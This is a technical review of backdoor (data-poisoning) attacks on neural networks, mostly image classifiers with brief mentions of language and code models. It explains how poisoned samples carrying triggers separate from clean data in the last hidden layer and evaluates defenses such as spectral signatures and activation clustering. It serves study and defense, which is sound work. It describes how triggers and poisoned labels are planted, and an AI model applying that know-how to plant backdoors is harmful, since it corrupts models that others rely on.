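# How backdoored neural networks represent triggered inputs: separation from clean examples in the last hidden layer

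## Backdoors, and what the last hidden layer can reveal

In a backdoor attack, a neural network learns during training to give the answer an attacker wants whenever an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. On ordinary inputs, the network works as its owner expects. Altering a small part of the training data is often enough to create a backdoor. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, date the first demonstrations on deep networks to 2017. Anyone who trains on data from outside sources, or downloads a model that somebody else trained, is at risk. Accuracy tests do little to detect backdoors, because a test set normally contains no triggers. This is one reason researchers began to look inside the networks, especially at the last hidden layer, where processing is nearly complete and only the choice of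 a class remains.

### A stop sign with a yellow sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, backdoored a detector that classifies US traffic signs as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. They copied training images of stop signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to each copy, and changed the copies' labels from "stop" to "speed limit". Then they trained the detector on the originals and the altered copies together. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered copies. The drop was larger on speed-limit signs, the class that received the false labels, where accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. The backdoored detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified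 the sign in the photograph as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

The altered copies are poisoned samples, which are training examples that carry both the trigger and the attacker's label. A triggered input is any input with the trigger on it, in training or at test time, so the photograph from outside the office is a triggered input but not a poisoned sample. The target class is the class that the backdoor makes the network assign to triggered inputs, here "speed limit". The source class is the true class of the images that are given the trigger, here "stop". This attack had one source class, but many attacks put the trigger on images from every class.

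The poisoning rate is the share of training data that is poisoned. Guo and colleagues define one rate for the whole training set and another for a single class, and the two can differ widely. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes. If an attacker poisons 150 images that all end up under one label, the rate is 0.3% for the whole set but about 3% for the target class. The per-class rate usually matters more here, because most analyses of hidden layers examine the data one label at a time.

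The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class, excluding inputs that already belong to that class because they would inflate the rate. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) measured an attack success rate of 99.9% on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images and a small patch as the trigger. Clean accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 92.0% without poisoning.

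Both of these attacks are dirty-label attacks, meaning that the label contradicts the content of the image. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves the labels alone and adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class, so a person checking labels finds nothing wrong. This can work nearly as well. Qi and colleagues measured 93.6% attack success for one clean-label attack, again with 150 poisoned images. A dirty-label poisoned sample differs from its clean classmates in both the trigger and the content (a stop sign among speed limits), and either could separate it from them in a hidden layer. In a clean-label attack the content matches, so any separation would have to come from the trigger or the attacker's other edits.

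### Why the same label does not require the same representation

An image classifier of this kind has two parts. The feature extractor g, which contains nearly all of the network, turns an image x into a representation h = g(x), the list of activations in the last hidden layer. A linear layer then computes one score per class, z = Wh + b, where W is a table of weights with one row per class and b is a list of constants. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. In the ResNet-20 that Qi and colleagues used, h has 64 numbers, so with ten classes W has ten rows and 64 columns.

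The count below shows how much of h the probabilities depend on. It was calculated for this report using elementary linear algebra and is not a published result.

Adding the same constant c to all ten scores multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(c), which cancels. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that training therefore does not constrain the overall level of the scores. The probabilities depend only on the nine differences z_1 − z_10 through z_9 − z_10. Each difference equals (w_k − w_10)·h plus a constant, where w_k is the k-th row of W. The nine fixed vectors w_k − w_10 span at most nine of the 64 dimensions, so at least 55 independent directions are perpendicular to all of them. Moving h any distance in one of these directions leaves all ten probabilities unchanged.

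For example, suppose there are two features and two classes, with scores z_1 = h_1 and z_2 = −h_1. The representations (3, 0) and (3, 8) give the same probabilities even though they are eight units apart, because the scores don't depend on the second feature.

Larger hidden layers have more free directions. VGG-16 and MobileNet-V2, two other networks in the same experiments, have 512 and 1,280 features, so with ten classes they have at least 503 and 1,271 free directions. Two inputs can also get the same label without having the same probabilities, since the target class only needs the highest score. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) applies much the same algebra to language models answering four-choice questions. At most four dimensions, out of 2,047 to 4,095, affect the choice of answer, so a large change to the internal state can leave the answer almost unchanged.

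A network could therefore keep triggered and clean inputs apart under one label, but this gives no reason to expect that training will separate them. Training has a known tendency to do the opposite, called neural collapse. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) describes how, when training continues after a network already fits every training example, the representations of examples with the same label contract toward their common mean. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) applies the idea to dirty-label poisoning. Poisoned samples carry the target label, so training should draw them toward the target class's mean. Granziol's two-dimensional plots of CIFAR-10 representations are consistent with this. With the trigger added, images from all nine other classes land in a compact region near the target class, though the plots don't show that they coincide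 with it.

Collapse is also typically incomplete in practical networks, as Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022) note in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*. Poisoning may weaken it further, though the evidence varies by dataset. Gu, Javidi and colleagues measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between them. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, it was 0.16 for a clean model, 1.35 with 5% of the whole training set poisoned, and 5.06 with 20%. They found no significant difference on CIFAR-10, and the measure barely changed on CIFAR-100 (0.89 clean, 0.92 at 1%, 0.88 at 5%). It also averages over all classes, so a high value does not establish that the extra spread comes from poisoned samples being separate from clean ones within the target class.

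*BadNets* gave an early hint that triggers produce distinct activations inside a network. In one of its traffic-sign models, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer, somewhat before the final layer, were active only when the trigger was present. The other neurons responded as they did to clean signs.

### Describing a cloud of representations

The representations of all training images with one label form a cloud of points, 5,000 of them in 64 dimensions for a clean CIFAR-10 class. The mean is the centre of the cloud, the average of each feature. The covariance is a table of how much each feature varies around its average and how each pair of features varies together. The top singular vector is the direction in which the cloud is most spread out. To find it, one subtracts the mean from every point, stacks the results as rows of a table, and takes the unit vector along which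 those rows have the largest total squared length.

For example, the four points (1, 2), (3, 2), (5, 3) and (7, 3) have a mean of (4, 2.5). The two features have variances of 5 and 0.25, and their covariance is 1. The top singular vector of the centered points is about (0.98, 0.20). It lies almost entirely along the first feature, with a slight tilt because the second feature tends to rise with the first.

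Principal-component analysis (PCA) can plot the cloud of points in two dimensions by projecting it onto its top two singular vectors. Projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two groups separated by a gap in the plot are at least as far apart in the original space. But groups that overlap in the plot may still be well separated along a direction the plot omits.

Most pictures of backdoored representations use a different method, t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbours together rather than preserve distances. For each point i, it converts the distance d_ij to every other point j into a similarity, exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) divided by the sum of the same expression over all other points. The scale σ_i adapts to how crowded the neighbourhood of i is. t-SNE then arranges the points on a plane so that their similarities on the plane match the original ones as closely as possible.

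Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that t-SNE recovers groups that are well separated in the original data. But the plot can also show clusters that aren't in the data. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE on 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions and, at one setting, got what looked like dramatic clusters. They also showed that the sizes of clusters in the plot mean nothing and that the distances between them may mean nothing.

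*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that data with strong clusters and data with almost none can produce the same perfectly clustered plot. Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves a t-SNE plot unchanged, because the extra factor cancels from the similarity formula, just as a constant cancels from softmax. For example, adding 100 to the squares changes distances of 1 and 2 to about 10.05 and 10.20, so a group that was twice as far away as another is now only 1.5% further away. The construction needs about as many dimensions as there are points, far more than 64, so it does not carry over exactly to 5,000 images in a small network. Even so, the result rules out treating the width of a gap in a t-SNE plot as a measurement.

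t-SNE can also hide a small odd group, which is the more worrying error when one is looking for a few poisoned samples. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. However, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, count finding outliers among the tasks that suit t-SNE. They recommend PCA for judging how far apart two already labelled groups are, because t-SNE tends to exaggerate the distance. Readers are likely to make that judgement when they see a plot with poisoned samples in red and clean ones in blue.

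A number computed from the original representations avoids the problem. The silhouette score of a point is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Put two points of one group at 0 and 2 on a line, and a single point of another group at 10. For the point at 0, a = 2 and b = 10, so s = 8/10 = 0.8. For the point at 2, b is 8 and s = 0.75. The point at 10 has no companions, and by convention its score is 0. Now move that third point to 1, between the other two. Both of them are suddenly closer to the foreign point than to each other, and each scores (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5. Scores run from −1 to 1 (Qi and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, which the formula contradicts), and the score of a whole dataset is the average over its points. For their patch attack on CIFAR-10, with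 poisoned and clean samples of the target class as the two groups, Qi and colleagues reported 0.47.

A network trained on poisoned data tends to give poisoned samples and clean members of the target class the same label but place them in different regions of its last hidden layer. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) detected this separation statistically in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. A 2022 study found it was visible in all six standard attacks tested, including the clean-label one.

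## 2018: Spectral signatures and the shifted-mean explanation

Tran, Li and Mądry based their statistical test on the claim that training amplifies a trigger, as it amplifies any feature that predicts the label. Suppose an attacker puts one coloured pixel on some pictures of planes, labels them "bird" and adds them to CIFAR-10, which already has 5,000 ordinary planes labelled "plane". Only the pixel reliably distinguishes the two sets of planes, so a network that fits both sets of labels must respond to it strongly. The pixel accounts for only 3 of the image's 3,072 numbers, but by the last layers its effect has to outweigh everything that makes the picture look like a plane. Tran and colleagues therefore expected the poisoned samples to have a clearly different mean representation from the clean birds.

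The last step of this argument, that marked planes end up apart from birds, is weaker than the rest. Amplification explains why the network represents a plane with the pixel far from a plane without it, but the network could fit the labels just as well by giving marked planes the same representations as birds. Tran and colleagues prove that a large enough gap between the two groups will show up in the covariance of the target class, but they offer amplification only as intuition and do not prove that training leaves a gap.

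### What a shifted mean does to the covariance

Let D be the distribution of clean representations in the target class, W the distribution of poisoned ones, and ε the fraction of examples with the target label that are poisoned. The representations of all examples with that label then follow the mixture F = (1 − ε)D + εW. D and W have means μ_D and μ_W and covariances Σ_D and Σ_W, and the difference between the means is Δ = μ_D − μ_W.

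The mean of the mixture is μ_F = (1 − ε)μ_D + εμ_W. Subtracting it from each group's mean gives

μ_D − μ_F = εΔ and μ_W − μ_F = −(1 − ε)Δ.

The clean mean stays close to the overall mean because clean samples dominate it, and the poisoned mean lies almost the full gap away. Measuring a group's spread around μ_F instead of around its own mean adds the square of this offset. For clean samples the result is Σ_D + ε²ΔΔᵀ, and for poisoned samples it is Σ_W + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ. Here ΔΔᵀ is the table whose entry in row i and column j is Δ_iΔ_j. Weighting the two groups by their shares gives

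Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + [(1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)²]ΔΔᵀ.

The bracket has the common factor ε(1 − ε), and what remains inside it is ε + (1 − ε) = 1. So

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first two terms are a weighted average of the spreads within the groups. The third term comes from the difference between the means. Along any unit vector u, it adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)(u·Δ)², which is largest when u points along Δ and zero when u is perpendicular to it. For example, if 95 points lie at 0 on a line and 5 points lie at 10, neither group has any spread, but the variance of all 100 points is 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75.

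This extra variance in one direction is called the spectral signature. The name refers to the spectrum of the covariance matrix, which is the list of variances along its principal directions.

### How far the mean has to move

Extra variance helps a defender only if it is large enough to determine the top direction v, and if the two groups then separate along v. Tran and colleagues call D and W ε-spectrally separable when some threshold t does both of the following: less than a share ε of clean points lie further than t from the overall mean along v, and less than a share ε of poisoned points lie nearer than t. Their lemma gives a sufficient condition. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, then

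‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

guarantees separability.

If σ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the condition becomes ‖Δ‖² ≥ 120, or a shift of at least about 10.95. A shift of exactly that size adds a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 × 120 = 5.7 along Δ, so the variance along the top direction v is at least 5.7. The spread within the groups contributes at most 1 in any direction, so at least 4.7 of the variance along v must come from the difference between the group means. The component of Δ along v must therefore be at least 9.95, compared with Δ's full length of 10.95.

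Along v, the clean mean now lies at most about 0.50 from the overall mean (0.05 × 9.95, the least favourable case), and the poisoned mean lies about 9.45 away. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with finite variance, at most σ²/t² of points lie further than t from their own mean. With σ = 1, this bound is 5% when t = √20 ≈ 4.47. So at most 5% of clean points lie beyond 0.50 + 4.47 = 4.97 and at most 5% of poisoned points lie within 9.45 − 4.47 = 4.98, which leaves just enough room for a threshold between the two values.

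The constant 6 is therefore about the smallest that works in this argument for a poisoned share of 5%. By the same calculation, a share of 9% requires a constant of about 7. Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, and their version of the lemma for finite samples uses 10. That version also requires more data as the number of features grows or the poisoned share falls.

The required shift scales as 1/√ε, because a small group adds variance roughly equal to its share of the samples, ε, times its squared distance from the rest. With a quarter as many poisoned samples, the shift must be twice as large to leave the same signature.

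| Poisoned share of the target class | Shift required, in units of σ | Variance added at that shift, in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| 5% | 11.0 | 5.7 |
| 3% | 14.1 | 5.8 |
| 1% | 24.5 | 5.9 |
| 0.1% | 77.5 | 6.0 |

The lemma's guarantee therefore may not cover an attack that poisons very few images, even if those images are far from the rest. Such an attack might still be detected.

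### From the condition to a removal algorithm

The algorithm that Tran and colleagues built on this result needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target class:

1. Train a network on the full training set, poisoned samples included.
2. For each label, collect the representations h_i of all images with that label and subtract their mean h̄.
3. Find v, the top singular vector of the centred representations.
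4. Give each image the score τ_i = ((h_i − h̄)·v)².
5. Delete the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples that seems plausible.
6. Retrain from scratch on the remaining images.

Squaring is necessary because the sign of v is arbitrary, so the poisoned samples may lie at either end of it. The factor of 1.5 allows for clean images that happen to score highly. The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images and delete images from every class, since any class could be the target. With a limit of 250, the defender deletes 375 images from each class, or 3,750 across CIFAR-10.

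Tran and colleagues chose four pairs of source and target classes by hand (airplane to bird, automobile to cat, cat to dog, horse to deer) and four at random (automobile to dog, ship to frog, truck to bird, cat to horse). The trigger was a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape, usually with a random position and colour. They added 250 or 500 poisoned samples to the 5,000 clean images of the target class, and called these rates 5% and 10%. The poisoned samples made up 4.8% or 9.1% of the enlarged class, and 0.5% or 1.0% of the whole training set.

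*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* used representations from the second-to-last residual unit of a ResNet, slightly before the last hidden layer, because this removed more poisoned images on average than using any other layer. Many other late layers also worked, and a VGG network gave similar results.

The full ResNet results cover 18 attacks at both rates. In 20 of the 36 runs, the algorithm removed every poisoned sample. The worst run left 57 of 250, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining. A few runs ended with attack success rates of 7% to 8%, but networks trained on clean data gave the target label to the same triggered images about as often, presumably because the two classes look alike. No run ended more than 1.5 percentage points above its clean baseline. Accuracy on clean images after retraining was 92.2% to 93.0%, compared with 92.7% for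 a network trained without poison, so deleting some clean images had little effect on accuracy. The algorithm also worked when the target class combined cats and dogs.

The poisoned samples that survived removal fit the amplification idea fairly well. A trigger that the network has learned less thoroughly should produce a smaller shift, and so a weaker signature. In the seven runs where the original backdoor worked less than 90% of the time, between 1 and 57 poisoned samples survived. In the other 29 runs, at most four did.

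Better evidence comes from running the same statistics on the pixels, where the method failed even after Tran and colleagues turned off data augmentation to keep the trigger in the same place in every image. Natural images vary so much in their pixels that a small mark barely changes the covariance. The trained network must therefore enlarge the difference between triggered and clean images.

Simpler statistics did not separate clean from poisoned samples, even on the learned representations. Vector lengths differed somewhat between the two groups but overlapped heavily. Projecting onto a random direction also failed, because a random direction in 64 dimensions captures on average only 1/64 of the squared shift. Tran and colleagues also tried existing robust-statistics defences designed for poisoning that lowers overall accuracy, but these did not reliably find the backdoor samples.

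Researchers still use the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-examines it for models that process program code. In its tests, every attack reached 100% success, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) apply the method in *SCRUB-FL* to federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. They pair it with a clustering method because some anomalous activation patterns may not be strong outliers along the top direction.

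### Testing the condition on measured representations

Tran and colleagues published a few statistics for two of their attacks, planes labelled as birds and cars labelled as cats. These are enough to check roughly whether the representations met the lemma's condition. The estimate below is this report's own calculation.

It assumes 500 poisoned images, so ε = 500/5,500 = 1/11. It also treats the published values as singular values of the centred matrix of representations, as the paper's text describes them. (The table's caption refers to the covariance matrix instead.)

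Adding the poisoned planes shifted the mean of the bird class by 6.19. This shift equals ε‖Δ‖, so the gap between the clean and poisoned means is 11 × 6.19, or about 68. The top singular value for the 5,000 clean birds is 1,194, which gives a variance of 1,194²/5,000 ≈ 285 and a σ of about 17. The condition requires a gap of √(6 × 285 × 11) ≈ 137, about twice the actual gap. For the cat class, the gap is about 81 and the condition requires 117.

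So neither attack met the condition, and other readings of the numbers don't change that. If the caption is right, the birds would need a gap of about 281. If there were only 250 poisoned images, the gap would be 130, which alone would produce more variance than the table reports for the top direction, so that reading contradicts the data. The poisoned samples might also have a larger σ than the clean ones, which would increase the required gap.

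Detection still worked, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The two attacks are not named in the removal results, but the runs that match their description left 7 and 0 of 500 poisoned samples. The same statistics suggest why detection worked even though the condition was not met.

With the planes added, the top singular value of the bird class rises to 1,613, a variance of 1,613²/5,500 ≈ 473. The gap between the two group means accounts for ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² ≈ 384 of the variance along Δ. That leaves at most 90 for the spread within the groups, so their pooled standard deviation along Δ is at most 9.5, and the means are at least seven standard deviations apart. The lemma greatly understates this separation because it takes σ² from the widest direction of the cloud, where clean birds vary far more than they do along Δ. Later methods address this by whitening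 the representations, which rescales them so that clean data vary equally in every direction.

Chebyshev's inequality is also pessimistic. It allows 5% of points to lie more than 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, whereas in a bell-shaped distribution only about 5% lie more than 2 away.

The remaining singular values are close to what the covariance formula predicts. The top two for the clean birds were 1,194 and 1,116, and with the planes added, the second and third are 1,207 and 1,130. The planes seem to have added a new top direction and moved the old ones down one place, almost unchanged. The cats show the same pattern. These are only two attacks on one network, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply to them, but they support the shifted-mean account of the covariance.

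### Whether a trigger moves every input by the same vector

The covariance argument concerns the means of two groups. People often read a stronger claim into it, that the trigger adds one fixed vector to the representation of any image. The two claims involve different vectors. For an image x_i, define the displacement

b_i = g(x_i with the trigger) − g(x_i),

and let b̄ be its average. If all poisoned samples come from one source class, then their mean is μ_source + b̄, and so

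Δ = μ_target − μ_source − b̄.

If the average displacement moved the mean of the planes exactly to the mean of the birds, Δ would be zero and the covariance would contain no signature, however large and consistent the displacement was across images. A common displacement therefore does not guarantee latent separation. Separation can also occur when the displacement varies from image to image.

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced a measure called trigger-activated change. They ran the same images through a backdoored ResNet-18 with and without the trigger, and averaged the size of the change in each channel (one feature map of a layer). In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the rest. But averaging sizes discards the sign, so the measure locates the channels that respond to the trigger without showing whether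 the trigger shifts different images in the same direction. A channel that rises by 3 for one image and falls by 3 for another scores 3, the same as a channel that rises by 3 for both.

In November 2025, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, kept the sign and looked at the last hidden layer. They approximate a triggered input as its clean representation plus the average change, then try to recover that change without the trigger. For each class k, they compute the shortest single vector s that moves every image in a clean reference set into that class:

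minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)·(h_i + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j,

where w_k is the row of final-layer weights for class k. For the target class of a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, s resembled the true average change closely, neuron by neuron. It was also unusually short. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, its length was 2.4 to 2.9 standard deviations below the average over classes, and the next shortest vector was never more than 0.6 below.

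Iwahana and colleagues then retrained the networks to keep the correct label even after adding s. The average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.7% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. The drop in attack success is poor evidence that s matches the trigger's effect, because the rate still fell to 4.7% in a control experiment that drew s at random from the vectors for all ten classes at each training step.

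The vector s is always a combination of the differences w_k − w_j, so it has no component in the many directions that leave the class probabilities unchanged. A trigger could move representations a long way in those directions, and s would not show it. The comparison also uses the average change, so it does not measure how much individual images depart from that average.

Changing a network's activations gives a more direct test. If the trigger moved every image's representation by the same vector, subtracting that vector would restore the clean representation exactly, and the network would classify triggered images as accurately as clean ones. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) averaged the displacements of 100 image pairs at five depths in networks backdoored by poisoning 10% of the whole training set. At each depth in turn, they subtracted the average from the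 representations of triggered images and ran the rest of the network. The results below are for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Without the subtraction, the network gave at most 5.3% of triggered images their true label.

| Attack and trigger | Accuracy on clean images | After first convolution | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 | After block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 91.8% | 91.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 78.6% |
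| Blended (faint image over the whole picture) | 93.6% | 93.0% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% |
| FTrojan (change in image frequencies) | 93.6% | 93.5% | 92.6% | 75.6% | 55.1% | 38.9% |
| Bpp (reduced colour depth) | 91.0% | 0.7% | 82.7% | 85.7% | 84.3% | 66.6% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 91.2% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 60.0% |
| InputAware (different trigger for each image) | 91.3% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 88.1% |
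| Blind (tampering with the training code) | 80.2% | 74.3% | 76.0% | 76.5% | 69.0% | 4.3% |

In every row, one vector applied at the right depth undoes most of the trigger's effect. Ahlers and colleagues tested 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network, and in ten of them, applying the vector at the best depth brought accuracy within one percentage point of clean accuracy. The InputAware row is striking because the triggers differ from image to image. The early layers respond to them differently, and only the last block turns them into something close to a single shift.

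For the other attacks, the common shift appears earlier and then becomes less uniform. Block 4, the closest of the five positions to the last hidden layer, gave the best recovery only for InputAware. Median recovery at block 4 over the 21 combinations was 58.7%. The displacements there still share a component, since the network classifies far more images correctly with the subtraction than without it, but they cannot all be equal.

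Results were similar in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, represent each as a vector called a token, and add one more token whose final state determines the class. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) computed the average displacement in 33 models with working backdoors. Adding it to all the tokens of clean images at one well-chosen layer moved 93.7% of the images into the target class. Subtracting it from triggered images restored the true label for only 53.8%. Subtraction is the harder test because it has to recover the image's own content, while addition only has to push the image far enough to reach the target class. As in the convolutional networks, a fixed vector worked less well in early layers when the trigger varied with the image.

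Karayalçin and colleagues also edited the weights so that no layer could write anything along the backdoor direction. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The one clear exception was the Blended attack on CIFAR-100. *BEEAR* (2024) describes a "relatively uniform" drift between inputs with and without triggers in several backdoored language models.

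Images may vary partly in how far they move along a shared direction. *UNICORN* (2023) describes a trigger as setting the representation's projection on one "compromised" direction to a specific value, while directions that carry ordinary content change little. If two images start at 1 and 4 on that direction and both end at 10, they would have moved by 9 and 6. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) scales the difference between triggered and clean means to length one, which keeps only its direction.

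Ahlers and colleagues tried a repair that fits this account. They reset each image's component along the backdoor direction to the average for clean images, instead of subtracting a fixed amount. This improved recovery for BadNets, Blended and FTrojan but could make it worse for InputAware and WaNet, so differences in distance seem to explain only some of the attacks.

The directions can differ too, especially near the output, where training moves the representations of inputs with the same label closer together. Plane and ship images start in different regions, so they need different shifts to reach the region of bird images. If the trigger shifted every image by the same vector, triggered planes and ships would stay as far apart as clean ones, whereas they would coincide if the representations of each label collapsed to a single point.

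## 2018 to 2020: Activation clustering and the traces of the source class

Whether triggered planes and ships stay apart depends on how much information about an image's original class remains in the last hidden layer. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argued that much of it remains, and that this is why poisoned samples stand out from clean images with the same label. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued that the trigger mostly determines the representation, regardless of what else is in the image.

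### Splitting every class in two

Activation clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, needs no clean reference data:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the last hidden layer's activations for every training image, and group them by label.
3. Reduce each image's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis (ICA).
4. Split each label's images into two clusters with 2-means.
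5. Test whether either cluster is poisoned.

Unlike PCA, ICA looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. Chen and colleagues found that ICA worked better, and that six or fourteen components did about as well as ten. 2-means starts with two centres, assigns every point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. It always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the method needs step 5.

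Chen and colleagues tried three tests for that step. One compares the sizes of the clusters, since clean classes tend to split fairly evenly and poisoned ones do not. Another uses the silhouette score, which should be higher when the class really consists of two groups. The third, exclusionary reclassification, takes the most computation. It trains a new network without one of the clusters and uses it to classify the removed images. The number assigned their own label, divided by the number assigned the most common other label, should be well above one for clean images and close to zero for poisoned ones.

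The experiments used three poisoned datasets. In MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, images with a few inverted pixels in the corner were labeled as the next digit up (9 became 0). In a set of US traffic signs, stop signs with a sticky note on them were labeled as speed limit signs. In a set of film reviews, positive reviews with the signature "travelerthehorse" were labeled as negative.

On MNIST, with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels in the same way gave 58.6%, below the 90% that calling every image clean would score. The F1 score, which balances missed poison against false alarms, was 99.96% for activations and 15.8% for pixels. With a third of each class poisoned, however, clustering the pixels reached 90.8% accuracy. A 5 among 6s already looks different in the raw pixels,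 so some of the separation on MNIST comes from the images themselves.

Activation clustering identified poisoned examples with 100% accuracy on the traffic signs, at both 15% and 33% poisoning, and on the reviews, where 10% of the negative class was poisoned. Of the 5,277 reviews labeled negative, 479 fell in the smaller cluster, whose most typical words included "good", "fun" and the signature.

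The table compares the three tests on the same classes with and without poison. Poisoned examples made up 15% of the target class, except for warning signs (30%) and reviews (10%).

| Target class | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean | Reclassification ratio, poisoned | Reclassification ratio, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 15% | 47% | 0.01 | 15.2 |
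| Digit 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 15% | 42% | 0 | 8.9 |
| Digit 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 15% | 43% | 0.01 | 8.4 |
| Digit 3 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 15% | 44% | 0.01 | 6.5 |
| Digit 4 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 15% | 30% | 0 | 15.5 |
| Digit 5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 15% | 37% | 0 | 9.4 |
| Digits 7, 8 and 9 merged | 0.15 | 0.11 | 15% | 30% | 0.01 | 23.7 |
| Speed limits | 0.13 | 0.11 | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 3.5 |
| Warning signs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 29% | 45% | 0 | 5.8 |
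| Negative reviews | 0.30 | 0.07 | 9% | 44% | 0.01 | 315.5 |

Silhouette scores ran from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. The poisoned 2s and the poisoned warning signs scored lower than three of the clean classes. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. At 0.12, a defender would catch eight of the ten poisoned classes with no false alarms. Warning signs scored 0.09 with and without poison, although the paper describes poisoned classes as consistently scoring higher than the same classes without poison. Yet 2-means separated the poisoned warning signs from the clean ones perfectly, so a low silhouette score is weak evidence that the two groups are mixed.

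Cluster size is unreliable for different classes. The poisoned warning signs made up 29% of their class, but two clean classes also split 30/70. Only the reclassification ratio separates poisoned from clean classes by a wide margin, at most 0.13 for poisoned classes and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

### What a poisoned sample keeps

Chen and colleagues attribute the clusters to the network's different reasons for assigning the same label. The network labels a clean 6 as "6" because it detects the features of a 6, and it labels a 5 with the trigger as "6" because it detects the features of a 5 together with the trigger. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) restates this as a general expectation that the representations of clean and triggered inputs will differ considerably, because neurons in the last hidden layer stand for high-level features and the two inputs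 have different ones.

Chen and colleagues give a reason to think that a network keeps the features of the 5 rather than discarding them once it detects the trigger. A successfully backdoored network can still tell clean 5s from clean 6s, so it must still compute the features that distinguish them, and a 5 with a few inverted pixels in the corner has nearly all the strokes of an ordinary 5. Source features therefore probably remain in the middle of the network. The argument is less conclusive for the last layer, since training also pushes the triggered 5 to the "6" side of the decision boundary.

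Their evidence for the last layer is a plot of activations projected onto the top three principal components. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with triggered 4s, 5s and 6s. In the plot, the poisoned samples form a group near the clean 4s, 5s and 6s and away from the clean 7s, 8s and 9s. Projection can only shorten distances, so the gap from the target class must be real, but the poisoned samples may be farther from the source classes than they appear. Their activations cannot be identical to those of their clean counterparts, since the final layer gives the two different labels.

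2-means also put the poisoned samples from all three source classes into one cluster, with 99.9% accuracy. The trigger may give these samples something in common. Alternatively, 4s, 5s and 6s may have been grouped together only because they are all unlike the target class and the algorithm was limited to two clusters.

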